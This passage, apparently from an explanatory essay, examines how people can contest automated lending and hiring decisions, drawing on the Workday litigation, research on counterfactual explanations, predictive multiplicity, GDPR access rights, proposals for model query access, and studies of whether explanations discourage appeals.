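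In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join an age discrimination claim. On 29 July it included people assessed by software from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought, and ordered Workday to list the employers that used the software. Without the list, applicants could not have known whether the case concerned them.

The plaintiffs have had less success in obtaining evidence of discrimination. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the data from its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the test results to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned its bias testing in a public fact sheet, but the judge held that this did not waive the privilege. Maatman and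 colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies put their lawyers in charge of such tests. If companies follow that advice, applicants could struggle to get the most informative evidence about a model's effects.

The judge also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' data on applicants, because Workday had no legal right to demand the data from those customers. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The plaintiffs won access to Workday's reports to the government about its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools and the figures might be evidence of what it knew about the tools' effects.

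None of these orders required Workday to explain a rejection. By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, and Workday asked the court to break up the group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI scored them. Members have to show that the software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, but most applicants can't tell that from a rejection email. Workday also says each customer decides which features to switch on, so whether the software evaluated an applicant may depend on the employer.

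Colorado's statute should produce some of the missing evidence for decisions made from January 2027. An employer that uses such a tool to help reject an applicant will have to tell the applicant so within 30 days and, if asked, name the tool and its developer. Two job applicants are seeking more disclosure under an older law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In January 2026 they sued Eightfold AI, another supplier of hiring software, in California, arguing that its scores are consumer reports under the Act. If a court agrees, employers would have to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, and applicants could dispute its contents.

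## Using an explanation to contest or change a decision

An explanation of the lender's refusal can help Ana prepare a better application or contest the decision. Computer scientists use "recourse" to mean the steps that lead to a better decision next time. Contestability is her ability to show that the refusal was wrong and have it reversed. People want explanations for both purposes. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) reports on workshops with 60 people in four countries. Participants wanted to learn how to raise a credit score, and one American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal."

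### Advice and grounds for appeal

Advising Ana to reduce her debt is recourse, because it tells her how to get a loan later. It gives her no ground for reversing the refusal, since the advice could be true even if the lender had judged her perfectly. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe recourse as concerning a future decision and contestability as concerning a past one. The two also tend to require different facts. Advice has to involve something a person can change, such as debt, whereas an objection is often about something the decision-maker should not have considered, such as ethnicity or age, which people can't change. A single counterfactual will therefore rarely serve both purposes.

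A counterfactual can also be bad advice. Ben would get a loan if he had a steady income and everything else stayed the same. But if he had to move to another town to find steady work, he would no longer have a long residence, so he would score 0.60 and the lender would refuse him again. Huang and Grote discuss proposals to recommend actions instead of feature changes, using a causal model that includes such side effects. They also mention the worry that a lender could use its advice to steer how people live.

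Recourse assumes that the two sides cooperate, with the applicant accepting the decision and the lender giving honest advice. In a dispute their interests conflict, because the lender may not want Ana to find its mistake.

### What makes a decision wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, try to define what an applicant like Ana would have to show. They judge a decision by the decision-maker's own standards. Most disputes never reach a court, and a lender can't easily dismiss an objection based on principles it has adopted.

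The lender wants to lend to people who will repay. A decision is normatively correct if it matches what the person would actually do, so refusing Ana is normatively correct only if she would default. "Normative" refers here to the lender's own aim, whether or not that aim is morally right. Nobody can observe a future repayment, so the lender relies on probabilities and accepts some mistakes. A decision is epistemically correct if it follows the lender's threshold, given the person's true features and the true repayment rate among people who share them. The actual decision depends on the model's estimate and on the features in the file, and either may be wrong. In symbols, with a threshold τ, the lender should grant a loan

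- normatively, if y = 1, where y is 1 for a person who would repay
- epistemically, if p(x) ≥ τ, where p is the true probability and x the true features

and it does grant one if p̂(x̃) ≥ τ, where p̂ is the model and x̃ the recorded features.

If 60 in 100 people with Ana's answers actually repay, her refusal is epistemically correct. Refusal is still normatively incorrect for the 60 who would have repaid, and Ana may be one of them. She might also object that the 0.65 threshold is too high, but Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside such objections to the lender's standards.

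They distinguish four levels of error, of which the highest gives the strongest ground for reversal.

| Level | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges what the person would do | Ana would repay |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not the one the threshold requires | People with Ana's answers repay 70 percent of the time |
| Somewhere contestability | The lender has made the wrong decision for some similar applicant | The lender should have refused a neighbour of Ana's |
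| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate for some similar applicant is off | The neighbour's true probability is 0.68, not 0.70 |

If the recorded features are right, an epistemic error about Ana implies an error somewhere among similar applicants, since she counts as one of them. But an error among similar applicants is only weak evidence that the lender was wrong about Ana, because almost every model is wrong about somebody.

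### Why explanations show only an error nearby

Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could find a model's mistakes by comparing an explanation with their own intuition. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea on counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, assuming in the applicant's favour that her intuition is correct.

A counterfactual can conflict with the intuition that similar people should get the same decision. Ana has a neighbour with a steady income, high debt and long residence, who scored 0.70 and got a loan. If Ana is right that a few years at an address shouldn't lead to different decisions, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may be the neighbour's loan. The lender could remove the inconsistency by refusing both.

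LIME can conflict with the intuition that a certain feature should only ever help, or only ever hurt, even when the model's decision is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues construct an example in which people have a single feature x between 0 and 1, the true probability equals x, and the approval threshold is 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x below 0.5 and 2 − 2x above it. For somebody at x = 0.6, LIME correctly reports that a higher x lowers the estimate, although in reality it raises the probability. The model is faulty, but it is right to approve this person, because its estimate of 0.8 and the true probability of 0.6 are both above the threshold. Its decisions are also correct for everyone within 0.1 of them. Even concluding that some estimate is wrong requires LIME's line to fit well enough that its mean squared error is smaller than the variance the line attributes to the feature.

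LIME would not help Ana at all, because each of the three advantages raises her score, as she would expect.

Anchors, which looks for short rules, could report that high debt and short residence lead to a refusal in the loan model. Ana might answer that a steady income is sufficient reason to lend. If she is right, her refusal is wrong, but she can show that from her principle and the refusal letter, without the rule from Anchors. Proving the principle is the hard part. The paper's mathematical counterexample concerns someone who doesn't meet the conditions of the intuitive rule. For such a person, a conflict between the intuitive rule and the explanation's rule again shows only that the model is wrong about some nearby case.

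Freiesleben and colleagues also found a conflict in the German Credit data. The model refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. Accepting only the larger request seems absurd, but a lender that corrected this might refuse both. Strange results were easy to find because the model was an unrestricted decision tree that was right in 68 percent of test cases, while accepting everybody would have been right in 70 percent.

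These examples assume that the intuition is right, which it often isn't. A lender can have good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently. Very high incomes sometimes come from volatile self-employment, so a higher income may not mean less risk.

The argument is convincing about reversing a decision, but an applicant may at first need only a review. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence sufficient to trigger a review from evidence sufficient to overturn a decision, and they define contestability by the lower standard. If Ana can show that the lender was wrong about either her or her neighbour, that seems a fair reason to review her file. A slope with the wrong sign in LIME's output is a weaker reason, since it may reflect an error that doesn't change any decision.

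### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can support reversing a decision. One is predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models make conflicting predictions about the same person.

Suppose the lender fits its model a hundred times, varying only choices that it has no strong reason to make one way or the other, such as the random starting point. All the models perform about equally well, but 60 refuse Ana and 40 accept her. If the correct decision is to refuse her, 40 of the models are wrong, and if it is to accept her, 60 are. A model picked at random from the hundred therefore has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong about her. In general,

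chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share that accept, share that refuse)

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend telling people this figure. They would have the lender draw the models at random, without regard to the applicant's features, so that it cannot choose models that happen to agree with it.

The figure doesn't show whether most of the models accept or refuse Ana. It is 10 percent if ninety models refuse her and ten accept her, but also if ninety accept her and the lender used one of the ten that refuse her. She has a much better case in the second situation, so a lender should report the shares of models that accept and refuse her. The figure can never exceed 50 percent, and it is zero if all the models agree, even if they have all learned the same mistake from the same old records.

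Disagreement between models may also give more people a claim than the lender can satisfy. In the earlier example, the lender could accept only 100 of 200 applicants with the same score. One model favoured settled residents, and an equally accurate one favoured newcomers. Whichever model the lender uses, 100 refused applicants can cite the other model, which favoured them, but the lender can't reverse all 100 decisions. It might have to choose by lottery or openly state another reason for preferring one group.

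### Wrong facts in the file

An applicant's case is much simpler if the file is wrong. Suppose the lender has recorded someone else's debts under Ana's name, and she can prove that her own are low. Her correct score is 0.80, and the lender should have given her the loan under its own rule. It could dispute this only by questioning the model it uses for every applicant.

Here "low debt would have been enough" does give Ana grounds for appeal, because she knows her debt was low all along. But she has these grounds only because the record is wrong, and if the lender had mentioned only her residence, she would not have known about the mistake.

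Correcting an error doesn't always change the decision. If Ben's file wrongly shows high debt, correcting it raises his score from 0.50 to 0.60, but he is still refused. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose letting people see the recorded facts and submit a limited number of alternative inputs to the model. Ben could then find out before he appeals that he would need to show more than the debt error.

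### Facts that the model never considered

The remaining kind of evidence, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, consists of facts outside the model that would change the decision if the lender considered them. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces drafts and handwritten notes. Ana might show that she has paid her rent on time for years.

Suppose 200 people with Ana's three answers apply, and half of them have such a rent record. Of the 100 with the record, 75 would repay, compared with 45 of the other 100. Without the rent records, the lender sees a repayment rate of 60 percent, refuses everybody and is wrong about 120 people. With the records, it lends to the first 100, of whom 25 default, and refuses the rest, of whom 45 would have repaid, so it is wrong about 70 people. Ana's refusal was epistemically correct given the three original features,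 but it becomes incorrect when the rent record is added as a fourth.

Freiesleben and colleagues base this on the principle of total evidence, discussed by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in 1947, which holds that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. They also offer a proof that the best possible model with extra features makes no more normatively incorrect decisions, on average, than the best possible model without them. That is true for a threshold of 0.5, but not for every threshold. Suppose a lender accepts applicants whose chance of repaying is at least 65 percent. If a group repays 68 percent of the time, the lender accepts them all and is wrong about 32 in 100. If a new fact splits the group into halves that repay 64 and 72 percent of the time, the lender refuses the lower half and is wrong about 46 in 100. Its expected profit still rises, because the loans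 it refuses were losing money. The principle therefore holds if mistakes are weighted by their cost, but extra evidence does not always reduce the number of people the lender wrongly turns away.

In practice, the lender has no model that includes Ana's rent record, so she must persuade an employee that it makes her a much better risk. Applicants will also tend to send only evidence in their favour, which the employee has to allow for. Freiesleben and colleagues think lenders have most reason to consider such evidence when the model predicts poorly or is uncertain about the applicant.

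### Whether European law already gives access

Freiesleben and colleagues write that the GDPR "arguably" entitles people to all this evidence, but they omit that qualification in their conclusion. The law supports their claim much more strongly for some kinds of evidence than for others.

Article 15 secures Ana's right to see the recorded facts by giving her access to her own data, and Article 16 lets her have mistakes corrected. Article 22 and the Consumer Credit Directive also give her some right to present new facts, but neither specifies how much weight the lender must give to her rent record.

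The claim that people already have a right to query the model is weaker. Freiesleben and colleagues read the right to an explanation as covering anything that helps a person understand the decision, including access to a testing interface. But in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, the EU's highest court suggested that a company could meet its duty by describing how different data would have changed the result. A company can do that in a letter, and it chooses which changes to describe. *Beyond Explanation* treats testing access as a right that a new reading of Article 22 could add, not one people already have.

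A right to learn about disagreeing models has the least support. The court requires an explanation of the procedure that the company applied, which didn't include models that the lender never used. Freiesleben and colleagues point to Recital 71, which calls for measures to minimise the risk of errors, but recitals aren't binding. A court could still order this disclosure if a lender claimed that accuracy had left it no choice.

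### Which mistakes counterfactuals reveal

Freiesleben and colleagues consider only whether the lender has misjudged the facts, and they leave discrimination to other researchers. Huang and Grote include discrimination and find counterfactuals most useful there. A rejected applicant may need only the statement "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview." The lender or employer can't rebut this by saying that some other change would also have reversed the decision, or that race wasn't the main factor. Huang and Grote think an applicant may rely on any true counterfactual that changes only a forbidden feature, even if a search program would rank it low.

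An applicant has more to prove when the model uses a proxy. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after a personality test. It would help him to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that his illness had lowered the result and that it didn't affect his work. Another applicant with the same counterfactual might have no such proof. Ana, whose explanation is that long residence would have been enough, would similarly need evidence that residence stands in for migration background and that the lender has no sufficient reason to use it.

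A complete check for discrimination requires many counterfactuals. A model might reject a woman of colour who would also have been rejected as a white woman or as a man of colour, but accepted as a white man. Ruling this out requires testing changes to combinations of characteristics as well as to each one separately. With ten characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 1,023 counterfactuals to test.

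Counterfactuals are less helpful when a pattern is sound in general but doesn't fit the person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as being at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that his rating would have been lower if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is reasonable, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. He can learn from the counterfactual which pattern to dispute, but he must know enough medicine to see why it doesn't apply to him. His diagnosis is overruling evidence in Freiesleben and colleagues' sense.

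Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank rejects Aisha's mortgage application because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if it happened to include that ratio. The bank could find the mistake more easily and reliably by showing her the record and asking whether it is correct.

### Letting people query the model

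Because a lender can choose harmless counterfactuals, Huang and Grote propose letting the applicant choose them. A refused applicant could submit a limited number of altered versions of their application and see each result. Ana could change only her length of residence to long, even though the lender's letter mentioned only her debt. Applicants also know things about themselves that are unavailable to a program, as Behm knew his medical history.

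People contesting a decision may not know which facts about themselves matter. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache, who knows every detail of their own life but can't tell which one is the cause. Following Vredenburgh, Huang and Grote therefore recommend adding case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge. Somebody who had handled other newcomers' complaints would tell Ana to test her residence first. Developers could also publish a short list of the features that usually matter most, to help people use a limited number of queries well.

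*Beyond Explanation* sets out the proposal in more detail. A person would have 30 days after an adverse decision to ask for access to a test copy of the model, and could then make 50 queries. The organisation would have to keep the version it had used. In the paper's example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 in a hiring system with a threshold of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. Such a result wouldn't automatically reverse the decision, but it would entitle her to an appeal in which the employer would have to justify the difference.

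In the paper, Matthew Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025 to show that explanations aren't enough. Among the cases that had ended, claimants succeeded in 101 of 109 when they had at least partial access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of 11 when they had none. Among claimants with access, those who had received a detailed explanation did no better than those who had received none. All four claimants who had a detailed explanation but no access lost.

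These figures can't show that access helps claimants win. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong. Stewart coded all the cases alone and counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so a well-argued case was more likely to count as one with access. Two of the paper's tables also give different totals for the cases without access. Stewart accepts that the link between access and winning probably reflects which cases get to court. It is safer to conclude that a good explanation was not enough for the few claimants who had nothing else. Six claimants who sued internet platforms also lost despite full access, because American law shields platforms from such claims.

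### Costs, secrecy and gaming

Each query reveals something about the model, and a competitor could pose as an applicant to collect the results. Researchers have shown that queries can be used to reconstruct a model or infer private information about people in the training data. Methods that protect privacy work only if the number of queries is limited, but Ana's chance of finding something useful grows with each query. Huang and Grote would set the limit according to how much is at stake.

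Someone who understands a model may also be able to game it. Huang and Grote worry that well-off people will find this easiest, so openness about models will increase inequality. For example, only an applicant with savings could clear a debt for a month.

The lender could also cheat by programming the test copy to ignore a change of name or graduation year while the working model still responded to it. Stewart compares this to carmakers cheating in emissions tests and proposes unannounced checks by regulators, records of any difference between testing and normal use, and penalties. Without such checks, a test showing that these details had no effect might mislead Ana more than a refusal letter would.

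Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training many models, opening them to queries and reading what applicants send in would cost money, and that access could expose company secrets. They reply that a right to contest is empty without evidence, and that an institution that can't afford to provide the evidence perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. This argument is stronger for mortgages than for a phone contract at 10 euros a month. Critics also object that nobody demands as much from human decision-makers. Huang and Grote answer that the critics' alternatives, such as having independent bodies test the models, give the affected person no role, but Huang and Grote don't say how much cost would be too much.

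For almost every decision, it makes sense to require that applicants be shown the recorded facts and that the model be rerun after a correction, since this costs little and reveals few secrets. It could also be reasonable to require a mortgage lender to let applicants query the model, and a court or regulator could order a comparison of many models when a lender's defence depends on accuracy.

### Whether explanations lead people to appeal

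All these proposals depend on people deciding to object. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed policy submissions that describe what people need before they can do so. They must know that a decision has been made and that they can challenge it, have enough information to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile, and be able to reach a reviewer. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) add that to make this judgement, people need to know what a system is for as well as how it weighs the features.

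An explanation may also make people less likely to object. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of 10 November 2026, reports that, on seven-point scales, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one, and emotional trust was 2.72 without and 3.60 with. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who had read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who had read how it reached its recommendation.

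The researchers see this as a way for courts to strengthen trust and legitimacy. That would be welcome if the ruling is right, since a pointless appeal wastes the loser's money and the court's time. If the ruling is wrong, the explanation makes the person harmed by it less likely to get it corrected. Suppose that 1,000 people lose their cases, that 100 of these rulings are wrong, and that explanations reduce the share who appeal from 50 to 40 percent whether or not the ruling is right. The court then hears 100 fewer appeals, of which 90 would have challenged correct rulings and ten would have challenged wrong ones.

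The reported results don't compare correct rulings with wrong ones, so it is unknown whether explanations discourage both groups equally. An explanation might alert some people to a mistake while reassuring everyone else, but the study's findings on why trust rose give some reason to doubt this. The strongest factor was that participants felt respected, which accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust, and a court can explain a wrong ruling as respectfully as a right one.

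Experiments on catching errors are not much more encouraging. In Goyal and colleagues' lending experiment, people who saw explanations accepted more of a biased model's predictions, even when the explanations had helped them notice the bias. But the participants were reviewing other people's applications. Someone like Ana knows her own circumstances and has a stronger motive to look for mistakes.

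Much research has instead measured whether explanations make decisions seem fair. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which clear, individual reasons made both human and machine decisions seem fair. Yurrita (2023) argues in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that researchers should judge such effects in relation to people's right to contest the decision. By that standard, an explanation is harmful if it makes a wrong decision seem fair.

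People who imagine a ruling may also behave differently from people who have lost a real case. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations in the United Kingdom, found no study of how AI-assisted decisions in the justice system had affected the people involved. Researchers could still learn more from imagined cases by planting a factual error in half the rulings, such as treating a debt the participant had already paid as unpaid. If an explanation works as a safeguard, it should make people more likely to appeal against the rulings with errors and less likely to appeal against the rest.
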